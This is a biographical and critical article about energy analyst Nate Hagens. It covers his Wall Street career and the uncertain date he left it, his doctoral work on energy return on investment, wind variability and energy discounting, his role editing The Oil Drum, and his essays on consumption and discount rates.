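# Nate Hagens: from Wall Street and The Oil Drum to The Great Simplification

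## The finance career and why Hagens left it

Nate Hagens (born 1969) is an American energy analyst and educator. He worked in finance until the early 2000s and has since written, taught and broadcast about how modern economies depend on fossil fuels. He expects dwindling supplies to force those economies to become smaller and simpler. He directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future (ISEOF), a nonprofit that began in 2008, according to the website of its podcast, The Great Simplification.

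After earning a master's degree in finance at the University of Chicago, Hagens worked in New York in the 1990s for the investment banks Salomon Brothers and Lehman Brothers, and later ran his own fund. He closed it in 2002 or 2003. About two years later he enrolled at the University of Vermont, where he earned a doctorate in natural resources. During those years he also wrote for and edited The Oil Drum, a volunteer-written website on energy that ran from 2005 to 2013. He then taught an honors course called Reality 101 at the University of Minnesota, for eight years according to the magazine Kosmos, and started the podcast The Great Simplification in 2022.

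### Peak oil around 2000

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins a lasting decline. The idea goes back to M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell who forecast in 1956 that production in the mainland United States would peak by about 1970, which it did. Hubbert worked out the future course of extraction from a few decades of past extraction and discovery, as Raise the Hammer's *Special Report* explains for lay readers. In its simplest form the method needs three quantities: P, the oil produced in a year; Q, all the oil produced so far; and U, all the oil that anyone will ever produce. Hubbert's followers assumed that

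P = kQ(1 − Q/U),

where k is a constant. Production starts low because the industry is small, ends low because little oil remains, and peaks when half the total is gone. Dividing both sides by Q gives a straight line, so an analyst can plot P/Q against Q for past years, extend the line to the point where P/Q reaches zero, and read off U. The weak spot is U itself. The formula treats it as a fact of geology, but how much oil is worth extracting also depends on price and technology.

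Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, brought the idea to a wide readership in 1998 with "The End of Cheap Oil", an article in *Scientific American*. Rawlins (2006), a retired nuclear physicist, recalls in *A Personal Peak Oil Discovery Process, Part I* that they expected production to rise until some time between 2005 and 2010 and then fall by a few percent a year. He pinned their graphs to his office door and did not worry much.

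Even people who took peak oil seriously disagreed about its date. In Resilience's *The way I saw things*, an Oil Drum contributor with industry experience recalls taking the unpopular position that 2005 was not the peak, and objecting to the straight-line method that others used to argue that it was. US shale oil later kept total world output rising, while Hagens, in The Great Simplification's *Peak Oil Ponzi Pyramids and Planetary Boundaries* (2025), interprets output elsewhere as having been flat or falling.

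Hagens has used the term "peak oil" more loosely. The blog post *Peak oil and climate change* (2007) quotes him defining it as the general period when demand for the things oil provides "will permanently diverge from our capacity to provide them". By that definition, a shortage could begin while production was still growing, if demand grew faster.

### The finance jobs

Hagens says he went into finance for the money. He tells the story most fully in a Greenpeace interview that Resilience carried in April 2023. He studied business with a minor in Chinese and spent a year in China, where he first suspected that environmental problems were linked to energy use. He told a podcast of the investment bank William Blair that nobody mentioned the word "energy" in the two years of his Chicago degree.

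His first job at Salomon Brothers was to call anyone with more than $100 million in assets and sign them up as a client. This was sales work, in which a broker suggests trades to wealthy customers and the bank earns something on each trade. It did not necessarily require much knowledge of the investments. In *The End*, Lewis describes joining Salomon in 1985, at 24, having never taken an accounting course, and being paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to give investment advice.

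Hagens found stocks boring and moved to bonds, currencies, commodities, swaps and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. Much of the work was simpler. In his November 2025 essay *11 Discoveries That Changed My Worldview*, Hagens recalls a client in his eighties who held $800 million in US government bonds with staggered maturity dates. The man lived in a tiny apartment, spent none of the fortune, and called to swear at Hagens if an interest payment had not arrived by noon on the day it was due.

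The standard biography lists Hagens as a vice president at both Salomon and Lehman and then president of a firm named Sanctuary Asset Management. Vice president is a less senior rank than it sounds. Such banks have many vice presidents, and Arjun Murti, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, described the rank to the Daniels College of Business as "mid-career level". The presidency is a different sort of job, because whoever runs a small fund pools clients' money, decides how to invest it and is accountable for the losses. No account says explicitly that Sanctuary ran the fund Hagens closed, though that is the natural reading.

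The full list of Hagens's finance jobs appears on the website of the documentary film *Living in the Future's Past*, and the same sentence appears word for word in *Dr. Nate Hagens*, a conference page from the Saudi university KAUST. The two pages therefore count as one source, almost certainly Hagens himself. Shorter accounts tend to name only one bank. Greenpeace's interviewer calls him a vice president at Salomon, while the Hawaiian farmer Richard Ha, in *Next 40 Years Will Not Be As Easy*, and the blog post *Nate Hagens on Energy, Resources and Human Demand on a Full Planet* (2009) mention only Lehman. These accounts don't contradict each other, since he could have held the same middling rank at both banks.

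Web searches turn up no independent confirmation of the biography's account of Hagens's finance career. They find no entry for him in FINRA BrokerCheck, the US brokerage industry self-regulator's free register of current and former brokers, no regulatory filing by his firm, and no press report from the period about him or the firm. Searches for the firm's name lead instead to Sanctuary Wealth, an apparently unrelated company. CAIA Association's *Patrick McGowan* mentions that company's "Sanctuary Asset Management Investment Council". The lack of records is weak evidence against the biography, because BrokerCheck generally drops people ten years after their registration ends, and until 2012 US law let many advisers with fewer than fifteen clients skip federal registration. Salomon was also absorbed into what became Citigroup, and Lehman went bankrupt in 2008.

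The dates of Hagens's Wall Street years are also uncertain. In a 2023 episode of The Great Simplification, he said he was at Salomon and Lehman "in the early nineties". But someone born in 1969 who finished college at the usual age, spent a year in China and then took a two-year degree would reach New York around 1994. *Local Ph.D. candidate discusses energy, natural resources* (2009), a report of a talk in the student newspaper Student Voice, fits that date better, since it describes him as a Wall Street broker at 26, in about 1995. If he started that late, the "ten years in finance" in his Kosmos biography is rounded up generously.

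Hagens's announcement that he was joining Goldman Sachs was an April Fools' joke. *There and Back Again*, an Oil Drum article copied on Resilience and dated April 1, 2010, says he is returning to finance as a managing partner at Goldman Sachs, in a new hedge fund called Cornucopia LLC.

### The reasoning behind the exit

Hagens traces his departure from finance to one of his clients at Salomon, who became interested in oil futures, contracts that set a price now for oil delivered later. Advising on such trades required a view of future supply, so Hagens began reading about oil. He told Greenpeace that he realised three things: that oil was enormously powerful, that the whole economy relied on energy though no one talked about it, and that fossil fuels would peak and decline within his lifetime. Hagens, then 27 and committed to a career in finance, found this "a gut punch".

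The physics behind the claim about oil's power is uncontroversial. A barrel of oil holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy. Hagens reckons that a person doing physical work delivers about 0.6 kilowatt-hours in a nine-hour day, so a barrel equals about 2,800 days of labour, or eleven working years. He then reduces the figure, by his own estimate, to about four and a half years because people direct their effort more efficiently than machines do.

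Economists would resist concluding from the size of that number that oil is wildly underpriced. Herman Daly, the economist who influenced Hagens most, explained the standard objection to him in an early episode of The Great Simplification. Water is nearly free even though life depends on it, while diamonds are expensive despite having little use, because price follows the value of the last unit bought rather than that of the whole supply. Oil can be cheap for the same reason. Hagens made a better argument in the same conversation, that buyers pay for oil's extraction but not for its formation or pollution. On depletion, mainstream economists can reply with Harold Hotelling's 1931 argument that owners who expect scarcity will hold oil back to sell later at a higher price, which raises the price now. That works only if owners foresee the scarcity and care enough about distant profits, and Hagens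 doubts both.

Everyone agrees that an economy needs energy, but they disagree about how much of economic growth it explains. A common textbook formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, calculates output from capital, labour and a productivity multiplier, with no term for energy. When Robert Solow fitted a model of this type to historical data, capital and labour left much of the growth unexplained (about 60 percent, as Daly remembered it), and Solow attributed this unexplained growth to technical progress. Hagens and Daly side with the physicist Reiner Kümmel, who attributes nearly all of it to energy.

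Conventional economists treat an input's share of total costs as a rough measure of how much it contributes at the margin. Hagens cites research by Carey King that puts energy spending at about 4 percent of GDP around 1999, a 700-year low. By this measure, 10 percent less energy would reduce economic output by about 0.4 percent. Kümmel's side thinks the loss would be many times larger because nothing can replace energy. The disagreement is mainly about substitution, and the April Fools' article mocks the optimists on this point by quoting Solow's remark that the world can "get along without natural resources". Solow's original sentence applied only if other inputs can very easily replace natural resources, and he went on to consider the case in which they cannot.

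It is close to a truism that production of a finite resource must eventually decline. "Within my lifetime" is a stronger claim, but it still allows decades, since Hagens was born in 1969 and might expect to see 2050. He also told Greenpeace that the resource "was soon going to decline", which would be true only if the contested early forecasts were right. If the realisation dates from age 27, about 1996, it came before the *Scientific American* article, and Hagens must have found a small specialist literature. That is possible for someone researching oil futures, but it is also the kind of detail people add to their memories later.

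His later accounts give some reason to suspect this. The 2025 essay again lists three lessons from the oil research, but now they are that price is a poor guide to energy's value, that the market leaves out environmental damage, and that oil is finite. He now describes the economy's dependence on energy as a separate, later discovery. "I didn't remotely understand this back on Wall Street," he writes, adding that it took him fifteen years and a doctorate. That is hard to reconcile with the Greenpeace interview, according to which he understood it at 27.

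### Externalities, Daly and the date of leaving

In the Greenpeace account, Hagens next learned about externalities, costs that fall on people or ecosystems outside a transaction, such as the damage from a factory's smoke. He complained that economic theory did not even include them, which is wrong as stated. Arthur Pigou analysed such costs in the 1920s, and Ronald Coase, who won the 1991 Nobel prize in economics partly for work on them, was on the faculty at Chicago. Speaking to Daly, Hagens made the more defensible claim that the *prices* of things leave the damage out, and said he had never thought about it before.

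Daly (1938–2022) was a founder of ecological economics, which treats the economy as a part of the natural world that draws in resources and puts out waste. He argued that economists could safely treat nature as infinite when the economy was tiny compared with the biosphere, but that as the economy grows and the biosphere does not, side effects that were once negligible take "center stage". Most economists accept these side effects, called externalities, as a flaw to correct with taxes or rules. Daly went further and inferred that growth itself can do more harm than good, an idea that could pass for "economic heresy", in the words of The Conversation's *The inconvenient truth of Herman Daly*. Daly told Hagens that he and his colleagues had set out to change mainstream economics from within and had failed.

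Hagens says Daly's books were "the main thing" that made him leave finance. In the podcast conversation, he says he read *For the Common Good* twenty years ago that month, read *Valuing the Earth* soon after, and left a year later. The two men also discuss William Shatner's space flight of a few days before, so the recording dates from October 2021, which puts the reading in October 2001 and his exit in about October 2002. That agrees with the Greenpeace interview, according to which Hagens returned his clients' money in 2002. But in *Episode #6*, the newsletter post announcing the same conversation, Hagens says he read *Valuing the Earth* in 2002 and that the fund closed six months later, and the newsletter's biography of him dates his change of focus to 2003.

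Hagens most likely shut the fund in the second half of 2002, which would reconcile the differing accounts, though no document from the time confirms the date. According to the newsletter post, he then spent six months hiking in British Columbia with a golden retriever and a backpack full of books, so his new working life would have started in 2003.

Either date leaves five or six years between the gut punch and the resignation. Hagens stayed in finance during that time and set up on his own, so the oil research can't have been enough by itself to make him leave. The earliest dated accounts, both from spring 2009, don't give it as the reason. According to the blog post, he left over externalities. According to the student newspaper, he left after watching clients with $200 million set a target of $400 or $500 million, reach it, and want more, while clerks earning $30,000 or $40,000 seemed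 content. These motives are compatible, and the clients appear again in the 2025 essay. But the account in which the oil research led him to resign appears only in much later interviews, when energy had been his subject for two decades.

Before leaving, or soon after, Hagens telephoned Daly and asked to become his student. Daly was not taking students and referred him to a colleague, Josh Farley, at the University of Vermont. In the podcast, Daly explained that he had been at odds with his department at Louisiana State University and left shortly afterwards for the World Bank. That cannot be right for 2001 or 2002, because Toman's *Remembering Herman Daly* says he left Louisiana in 1988 and taught at the University of Maryland from 1994. Daly was probably thinking of earlier applicants.

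## The Vermont doctorate on net energy

Hagens spent about five years on the doctorate. His co-advisors were the ecological economists Jon Erickson and Robert Costanza, and Josh Farley, the colleague Daly had referred him to, sat on the examining committee. *Towards an Applied Net Energy Framework* (Hagens 2010) brought together five papers about net energy, the energy left for society after subtracting what it takes to find, extract and deliver it. His main co-authors were Kenneth Mulder, who taught at Green Mountain College in Vermont, and a colleague, Hannes Kunz.

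Hagens argued that money is a poor guide to energy choices because banks can create credit with no physical resource behind it. He wanted to do the accounts in energy and other natural resources instead, though two of the papers use methods from finance, his old profession. He thought it "unlikely that biophysical analysis will ever be integrated into our current economic system", and wrote for whatever system might replace it.

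### Why studies of the same fuel disagree

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it. A source with an EROI of 1 yields no net energy. At an EROI of 20, the energy industry uses 5 percent of the energy it produces, and at 2 it uses half. A fall from 50 to 20 therefore reduces the share left for the rest of society by three percentage points, while a fall from 5 to 2 reduces it by thirty. Analysts call this steepening the net energy cliff. To supply the rest of society with 85 million barrels of oil a day from a fuel with an EROI of 2, the industry would have to produce 170 million.

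It is hard to decide what counts as energy "used". Hagens gives the example of two economists who disagree about the EROI of gasoline. It takes 1 megajoule (MJ) to find and pump 10 MJ of crude oil, and another 1 MJ to refine it. One economist counts both as inputs and divides 10 by 2, for an EROI of 5. The other assumes that the refinery runs on 1 MJ of the crude, which leaves 9 MJ of gasoline from 1 MJ of input, for an EROI of 9.

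Hagens sided with the lower figure. Energy that a process makes and then burns could have gone to some other use, so he counted it as an investment:

EROI = (E_out + E_lost − E_in) ÷ E_lost,

where E_lost is all the energy that turns into waste heat along the way. For gasoline this gives (9 + 2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 5, whichever way the economists draw the diagram. The correction matters more for cellulosic ethanol, a fuel from the woody parts of plants, because its producers burn large amounts of leftover plant matter to run the process. The usual ratio is 27.1 ÷ 5.3, or 5.1, and the corrected one is 56.1 ÷ 34.3, or 1.6. (Hagens prints 5.5 and 1.7, which don't follow from the numbers beside them.)

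Norway and Cavalié (2026), in *What Do EROIs Measure?*, argue for the opposite rule. Energy that a producer burns on site never reaches society, so they treat it as lost output and leave it out of the investment. They argue that counting it as investment confuses energy the producer could have delivered with energy it actually invested. They also show that a producer who burns a quarter of its own output can never have an EROI above 3 under the standard formula, even if it needs nothing from outside. Switching formulas alone raises the EROI of US oil and gas in 2007 from about 11 to between 15 and 24.

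The two conventions in this dispute give different ratios but the same energy surplus. One economist's gasoline leaves 10 − 2 MJ for society and the other's leaves 9 − 1 MJ, so both leave 8 MJ. The two ethanol ratios also leave the same surplus, 21.8 MJ per litre. *A General Mathematical Framework for Calculating Systems-Scale Efficiency of Energy Extraction* (2011), a paper from Stanford University, describes uses for both kinds of ratio. Counting everything burned gives a better idea of environmental damage, while counting only energy from outside gives a better idea of how much a source could add to society's supply. Colorado oil shale looks far better on the outside-energy measure because the shale itself provides most of the heat for extraction.

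Mulder and Hagens (2008), in *Energy Return on Investment*, had tried to make such differences visible by giving each kind of EROI its own name. First-order EROI counts only the energy used directly. Second-order EROI adds the energy that went into making other inputs, such as fertilizer and machinery, and gives credit for by-products:

EROI = (E_out + energy credit for by-products) ÷ (E_in + energy embodied in other inputs).

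Third-order EROI adds the energy needed to prevent or repair environmental damage. At each level, analysts can convert resources such as land and water into energy equivalents or report them separately.

Published EROIs for corn ethanol, the main subject of dispute at the time, ranged from 0.78, a net loss, to 1.6. Readers could use the new names to see why two such studies differed, but not to decide which was right. Even second-order EROI can vary widely with the treatment of by-products. Crushing soybeans for fuel leaves meal that farmers feed to animals, and the choice to divide the energy input between oil and meal by weight, price or heat content can change the result by a factor of two or more. Mulder and Hagens preferred third-order EROI because it covers the most, though they admitted it is the least precise.

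### Energy per litre of water

A fuel can have a decent EROI and still need too much of another resource, such as water. In *Burning Water*, Mulder, Hagens and Fisher (2010) therefore calculated how much energy various technologies return for each litre of fresh water they use.

For soy biodiesel, growing the beans takes 76.82 litres of water per megajoule of fuel. The beans also yield meal, and turning their oil into biodiesel also yields glycerin, so the biodiesel should not bear the whole cost. Going by market value, 34.4 percent of the water belongs to the oil and 82.1 percent of that share to the biodiesel, which comes to 21.70 litres. Processing adds 0.11 litres, for a total of 21.81 litres per megajoule, or about 0.046 MJ per litre. Some of that energy has to go back into making more fuel. With an EROI of 2.80, only 1.80 of every 2.80 MJ is surplus, so

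net return = (1 ÷ 21.81) × (1.80 ÷ 2.80) ≈ 0.030 MJ per litre.

Petroleum diesel returns 285.3 MJ per litre of water before the same adjustment and 228.4 MJ after it, more than 7,000 times as much as soy biodiesel.

The exact multiple is not very reliable. The diesel figure relies on average data for US refining, while nearly all of soy's water goes to the crop, and farmers in wetter places can grow it without irrigation. The results also depend on whether "using" water means withdrawing it or consuming it. A nuclear plant with once-through cooling has a net return of 0.027 MJ per litre withdrawn, slightly worse than soy biodiesel, but 6.21 MJ per litre consumed, because most of the water returns to its source.

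The broader warning about irrigated fuel crops holds up better. Hagens puts the energy needed to desalinate seawater at 0.11 MJ per litre, more than twice what soy biodiesel returns, so watering the crop with desalinated seawater would lose energy. Wind turbines and solar panels largely avoid the problem because they need little water once running.

### Discounting energy

Ordinary EROI adds up a project's energy without regard to when it arrives. Investors don't treat money that way. They mark down future returns by a discount rate, a yearly percentage, before comparing them with money today. Hagens and Kunz did the same with energy:

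time-adjusted EROI = Σ [E_out(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ Σ [E_in(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t],

where t is the year and r the discount rate.

A simplified wind turbine shows the effect of discounting. Suppose that building it takes 1 unit of energy and that it then returns 0.96 units a year for 20 years, or 19.2 in all. At a discount rate of 8 percent, 1 unit a year for 20 years is worth 9.82 units today, so the turbine's output is worth 0.96 × 9.82, or about 9.4. Hagens calculates an EROI of 9.88, a little higher because he spreads some of the input over later years, so that it is discounted too. At 15 percent, his figure drops to 6.39.

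For comparison, Hagens took an oil and gas field in Louisiana that produced 85 percent of its output in the first four of its seven years. Discounting at 8 percent lowers its EROI only from 10 to 9.94, because the output comes early and much of the input comes late, so both shrink by about the same proportion. But the starting figure of 10 is an industry average, and Hagens had no yearly energy data for the field, so he assumed that its operator used energy when it spent money. If all the energy had gone in before the first oil came out, the discounted EROI would be about 8.

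The result depends on the discount rate. Wind comes out well ahead of the Louisiana field at 5 percent, level with it at 8 and behind it at 10. Hagens declined to say which rate was correct. He cited studies in which individuals discount the future by about 20 percent a year, a US government rate of 7 percent for public projects, and the Stern Review on climate change, which used 1.4 percent or less.

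Whether physical energy should be discounted at all is open to question, since a megajoule does not lose 8 percent of its heat each year. In an adaptation of the chapter, Resilience's *Applying time to energy analysis* (2010), Hagens conceded that on purely physical grounds energy should become *more* valuable over time, since people tend to use up the best sources first. He argues for discounting because humans and other animals prefer immediate rewards. That preference may explain what people choose, but including it makes EROI depend on human impatience, when its main attraction was that it didn't depend on preferences or prices. A high discount rate also favours emptying oil fields quickly, which is an odd thing for a critic of depletion to build into the measure.

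Ignoring time is no better. The Stanford paper points out that a bond paying back $1.20 for every dollar is an excellent investment over three months but a poor one over ten years. Energy researchers had studied the problem long before Hagens. In 1982, Hannon's *Energy discounting* presented a way to compare energy processes by the surplus they produce. Hagens reports that discounting had the largest effect on nuclear and solar power, which need so much energy up front.

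Growth provides a better reason than impatience to use the formula. If an industry builds 20 percent more turbines each year than the year before, the number of turbines of each age falls by a factor of 1.2 for every additional year of age. The industry's total energy output this year, divided by its total energy input this year, therefore equals the EROI of one turbine discounted at 20 percent, the industry's growth rate.

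Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014), in *Can we afford storage?*, looked at renewables in this way, as industries that must reinvest some of their electricity to grow. Wind capacity was then growing by about 20 percent a year and solar by about 60 percent. On Hagens's figures, a wind industry growing that fast would return 5 units of energy for each unit it invested in the same year. A solar industry growing at 60 percent would get back only about half of what it invested each year, even though its panels would return 8 units for each unit invested over 25 years. It would drain energy from the rest of the economy until its growth slowed.

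### Wind as a volatile investment

Electricity is worth more when it arrives at the moment people want it. Hagens and Kunz treated the mismatch as a form of financial risk. They took hourly figures for wind power and electricity demand in Denmark and Spain, and scaled up the wind until its output over the year equalled demand. Then they added together every hour's surplus or shortfall:

handicap = Σ |demand − supply| ÷ Σ demand.

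Western Denmark used 20,550 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2009. The scaled-up wind farms produced 7,243 GWh too much in some hours and 7,243 GWh too little in others, a combined handicap of 70.5 percent. Spain's wind farms span several weather systems, and their handicap was 49.4 percent. The handicap was 19.8 percent for a steady nuclear supply and zero for gas, because operators can turn gas plants up and down. Reducing wind's EROI of 19.2 by the two wind handicaps leaves 5.7 for western Denmark and 9.7 for Spain.

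This method counts the same misplaced energy twice. If the Danes threw away all the surplus, they would still use 65 percent of the wind power, and its EROI would fall to about 12.4. Some other source would have to fill the shortfall, at a cost, but the turbines don't lose that energy. Under this method, a source that delivered a whole year's electricity in one hour would have a handicap of nearly 200 percent and therefore a negative EROI, which is impossible.

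Hagens and Kunz checked the result by pricing the gas plants needed as backup, and got 71.2 percent for western Denmark. The close match is less reassuring than it seems, because the same discarded surplus makes up half of each figure.

They also considered storage but abandoned the idea. They estimated that a 150-megawatt wind farm would need two reservoirs, one 100 metres above the other, each nearly two kilometres square and 40 metres deep.

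All this follows from requiring one source to meet all demand. Wind actually supplied about a quarter of western Denmark's electricity at the time, and exceeded demand only in the windiest hours. The calculation also ignored trade with neighbours, although Hagens mentioned that Norway's dams could help. It is a reasonable way to show how hard it would be to run a country on wind alone, but the percentage doesn't apply to wind as one part of a mixed grid. Investors handle the same problem by holding assets whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Hagens acknowledged in his closing remarks that a source's fit with the whole system matters more than its own variability.

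He nevertheless went on to rank energy sources one by one, using a version of the Sharpe ratio. In finance, this is an investment's return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the variability of the return. Hagens made gas the risk-free asset:

Sharpe EROI = (EROI − EROI of gas) ÷ (EROI × s),

where s measures how far a source's supply strays from demand. Gas has an EROI of 6 after power-plant losses. Coal, at 18 with an s of 20.9 percent, scores 12 ÷ 3.8, or 3.2. Nuclear scores 1.7. Wind has the highest EROI of all at 19.2, but its s is 86.8 percent, so it scores only 0.8. Solar comes last with 0.3.

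The solar score is partly a guess, because Hagens had no hourly data for solar and assumed a pattern like wind's, with a somewhat better fit to demand. The problem with the wind score is the formula itself. EROI appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a source with wind's variability could never score more than 1 ÷ 0.868, or about 1.15. Wind would therefore rank below nuclear however high its EROI. Gas is also a strange choice of safe asset for someone who expected gas production to peak, and Hagens explicitly left out the risk of interrupted fuel supplies.

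The last table in the dissertation combines the discounts for time and variability:

| Discount rate | Wind: time only | Wind: time and variability | Solar: time only | Solar: time and variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.4 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 15% | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

These numbers contain a mistake. The reductions for variability are about 40 percent for wind and 50 percent for solar, but the footnotes list them as 60 percent for wind and 40 percent for solar. Someone may have multiplied wind by 0.6 instead of 0.4, though that wouldn't explain solar. With the percentages in the footnotes, wind at a 20 percent discount rate would fall to 2.0, and solar would be slightly above 1. The error affects one of Hagens's most striking results, since he singled out solar's 0.9 as a return below break-even. Even 0.9 would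 not mean that a panel uses more energy than it produces, because the calculation starts from an EROI of 8.

The theory reappeared in a journal article, *The Influence of Output Variability from Renewable Electricity Generation* (2014). In its chart of 99 countries, every country with an income above $20,000 a head had electricity available at least 98 percent of the time. The article takes this as a sign that reliable power makes countries rich, but wealth could also produce much the same pattern by allowing countries to buy better grids.

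### The 2010 figures today

The wind and solar figures Hagens used are now dated. The wind figure comes from a single Italian wind farm, which he chose because it was close to the average in a review of earlier studies. The solar figure, 8, is the top of a range from 2005, before manufacturers had built most of the panels now in use. Panels have since become more efficient and need less silicon, so 8 is not a sensible estimate for a new panel. If solar's EROI doubles and the timing stays the same, every time-discounted figure for solar also doubles.

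The fossil-fuel figures are also less settled than they looked. Norway and Cavalié recalculated the EROI of Chinese coal between 1995 and 2010 as 85 to 220, compared with 25 to 35 by the standard method. They left renewables for later research. Wind turbines and solar panels consume very little of their own output, so the new formula would probably change their EROIs much less and widen the apparent lead of fossil fuels. But those coal figures describe fuel at the mine, and a fair comparison with wind has to include the energy lost in generating electricity, which is more than half of the energy in the coal.

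Storage has changed more than Hagens foresaw. Grid operators in places such as California now charge large batteries with midday solar power and use them in the evening. Longer shortfalls are still hard to cover. In Hagens's all-wind scenario for western Denmark, the accumulated shortfall in 2006 reached 2,771 GWh by late October, or about seven weeks of demand, far more than batteries can hold at a reasonable cost. Denmark as a whole now gets more than half its electricity from wind without weeks of storage, largely by trading power with Norway, Sweden and Germany.

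## The Oil Drum and the institute that published it

During his doctorate, Hagens also helped run The Oil Drum, which reached far more people than a dissertation on net energy could. Two professors started the site in spring 2005. Dave Summers, a mining engineer in Missouri, had begun blogging because he was irritated by news articles that got the technical side of oil wrong, as he recalls in Resilience's *To Forbes* (2013). Kyle Saunders, a political scientist at Colorado State University, had his own blog and managed the new site.

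Hurricanes Katrina and Rita built The Oil Drum's readership. They struck oil platforms and refineries in the Gulf of Mexico in August and September 2005, and people came to the site to find out how much production had stopped. Rita was the first event to draw more than 200 comments, according to the site's farewell article, which EHS Manager copied in *The Last Post of The Oil Drum* (2013). The Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident later pushed traffic above 75,000 visits a day.

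By 2010 about 25 volunteers worked on the site. An anonymous editor who went by Leanan compiled Drumbeat, a daily digest of energy news. Others wrote articles full of charts and calculations, which readers tried to find flaws in.

Robert Rapier, then a chemical engineer at a ConocoPhillips refinery in Montana, tested the straight-line version of Hubbert's method on old data and found that it could not have identified the US peak until about seven years afterwards. He then applied it to an imaginary country whose production rises slightly every year forever, and the method still predicted a peak.

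The second result is easy to reproduce. Suppose a country pumps 100 units of oil in its first year and one more each year after that. Annual production divided by the running total is 109 ÷ 1,045, or 0.104, in year 10, and 119 ÷ 2,190, or 0.054, in year 20. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at a total of about 3,435 units. The method therefore puts the peak at half that total, which the country passed in year 16, even though its production never stops growing. Some readers accused Rapier of ulterior motives, but Stuart Staniford, one of the site's most respected analysts, agreed with him.

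### From "thelastsasquatch" to editor

Hagens first posted under the name "thelastsasquatch". In a farewell to the site that appears on Resilience, Rapier takes credit for persuading him to use his own name.

No source gives the date Hagens became editor. By October 2007 he was one of the three people who spent the most time steering the site's content, and in January 2008 *U.S. News & World Report* interviewed him as its editor. He seems to have stepped back in late 2009 or early 2010. The April Fools' article mentions an absence of about six months, and a news report of a talk in Kansas, copied in EHS Manager's *U.S. addicted to energy, oil, debt* (2010), says he was editor "until recently".

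Hagens's grander titles come from later biographies. The farewell article calls him "lead editor", while ISEOF calls him "managing editor", a title the farewell article gives to the petroleum geologist Arthur Berman. The reports from 2009 and 2010 call him just "editor", or "online editor" in the student newspaper. "Lead editor" fairly describes his work, since one or two people did most of the editing, but it may never have been a formal title.

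### Essays on wanting more

While most contributors argued about how much oil was left, Hagens asked why people wanted so much of it. A friend of his who writes the blog The Automatic Earth (2019) says they both owe a great deal to Jay Hanson, an early online writer on resource depletion who brought genes and the brain into discussions of energy and economics.

In *Climate Change, Sabre Tooth Tigers and Devaluing the Future* (2007), Hagens asks a friend in New York what he would do about a sea-level rise of 17 feet or more. The friend's answer depends on when it would happen, but he never offers to give up his SUV. If it came by 2100, he says, it would be someone else's problem. If it came by 2050, he would tell his sons to buy land inland. With eight years' warning, he would move to the Rockies and switch his retirement savings from stocks to bonds. If it were coming that August, he would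 take the family on some expensive trips and then hunker down.

Hagens explained this with discount rates, which he later applied to energy in his dissertation. Standard economic models apply the same rate to every period, but in experiments people discount the nearest days most steeply. Hagens cites the Harvard economist David Laibson's figures of 12 percent for the first five days and 4 percent for days 20 to 25. Someone can therefore sincerely plan to start saving next month and change their mind when the month comes.

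He thought evolution had produced this impatience, because animals that put off eating often lost the food. Among his examples were two closely related monkey species. One eats tree gum, which oozes out slowly, and the other eats insects, which escape. The gum-eaters were more willing to wait for a larger reward.

Some of the science Hagens relied on has not held up well. He used the "triune brain", the idea that the human brain consists of a reptile's brain with a mammal's and then a rational one added on top, which neuroscientists have largely abandoned. He cited the experiment in which children who waited for a second marshmallow did better in later life. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues found a link about half as strong, and most of it disappeared when they accounted for family background and early ability. He also wrote that the future has no value at a discount rate near 100 percent,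 but by the usual formula a payment due in a year would still be worth about half its amount today.

The practical argument doesn't depend on those details. If people barely react to distant dangers, better graphs of oil depletion won't change much. Hagens told his fellow contributors that readers took their work as "an interesting horror movie". He preferred methods that had been shown to change behavior. In one study he cites, telling students they were tidier than others reduced littering, while teaching them about pollution did not. Grist, an environmental news site, enthusiastically recommended the essay but warned anyone with a "kneejerk aversion to evolutionary psychology".

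A year later Hagens published "I am Human, I'm American, and I'm an Addict…". In the opening, which appears in Energy Bulletin's *Deep thought* (2008), he complains that people who discuss energy argue about how to supply it but don't question what it is used for. He revised the essay for a book, and in that version, which appears in Resilience's *Fleeing Vesuvius* (2011), he names two drives behind overconsumption, status and novelty.

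The case for novelty relies on an experiment by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz. Thirsty monkeys heard a tone and then got a squirt of juice. When Schultz suddenly doubled the juice, their dopamine neurons went from firing about 3 times a second to 80. After several more trials the rate was back to 3, although the juice was still doubled. Hagens believed consumers adjust in the same way, so each new comfort soon feels normal and they need something more to get the same excitement.

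Status has no natural limit either, because it depends on what others have. The economist Robert Frank asked Americans whether they would rather have a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbours whose houses were 6,000, or a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbours whose houses were 2,000. Most chose the smaller house. Hagens did not think anyone could abolish this competition, but he hoped taxes and new social values could direct it towards things that use fewer resources.

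The comparison with addiction goes further than the evidence. Schultz's monkeys stopped reacting because they had learned to expect the larger squirt. That doesn't show that they enjoyed it less or needed a bigger dose, as a drug addict does. Oil use in rich countries also didn't keep growing like an addict's habit. In Resilience's *What The Oil Drum meant* (2013), Staniford points out that consumption in the mostly rich countries of the OECD had declined from a peak in 2005. Behaviour did change when oil became expensive, although Hagens had called "price will change behavior" a mantra. He could reply that people crave what oil does for them, not oil itself, and that some of the energy use had moved to factories in Asia.

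Still, the essays added an idea that the supply analysts lacked, that finding more oil only postpones the problem if people's wants grow with the means to satisfy them.

### The Goldman Sachs joke

Hagens's 2010 April Fools' article, which is still on Resilience, presents the opposite of his opinions. He announces that resources are unlimited. His imaginary hedge fund will bet against energy companies, especially those with the lowest costs, buy companies that use a lot of energy, and borrow more whenever it can.

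Some of the jokes are about real economists. Hagens praises the "air-tight logic" of Julian Simon, who argued that people on average create more than they use, and that this is always true of every metal, fuel and food. Simon was hard to dismiss, because in 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over the next decade, and he won.

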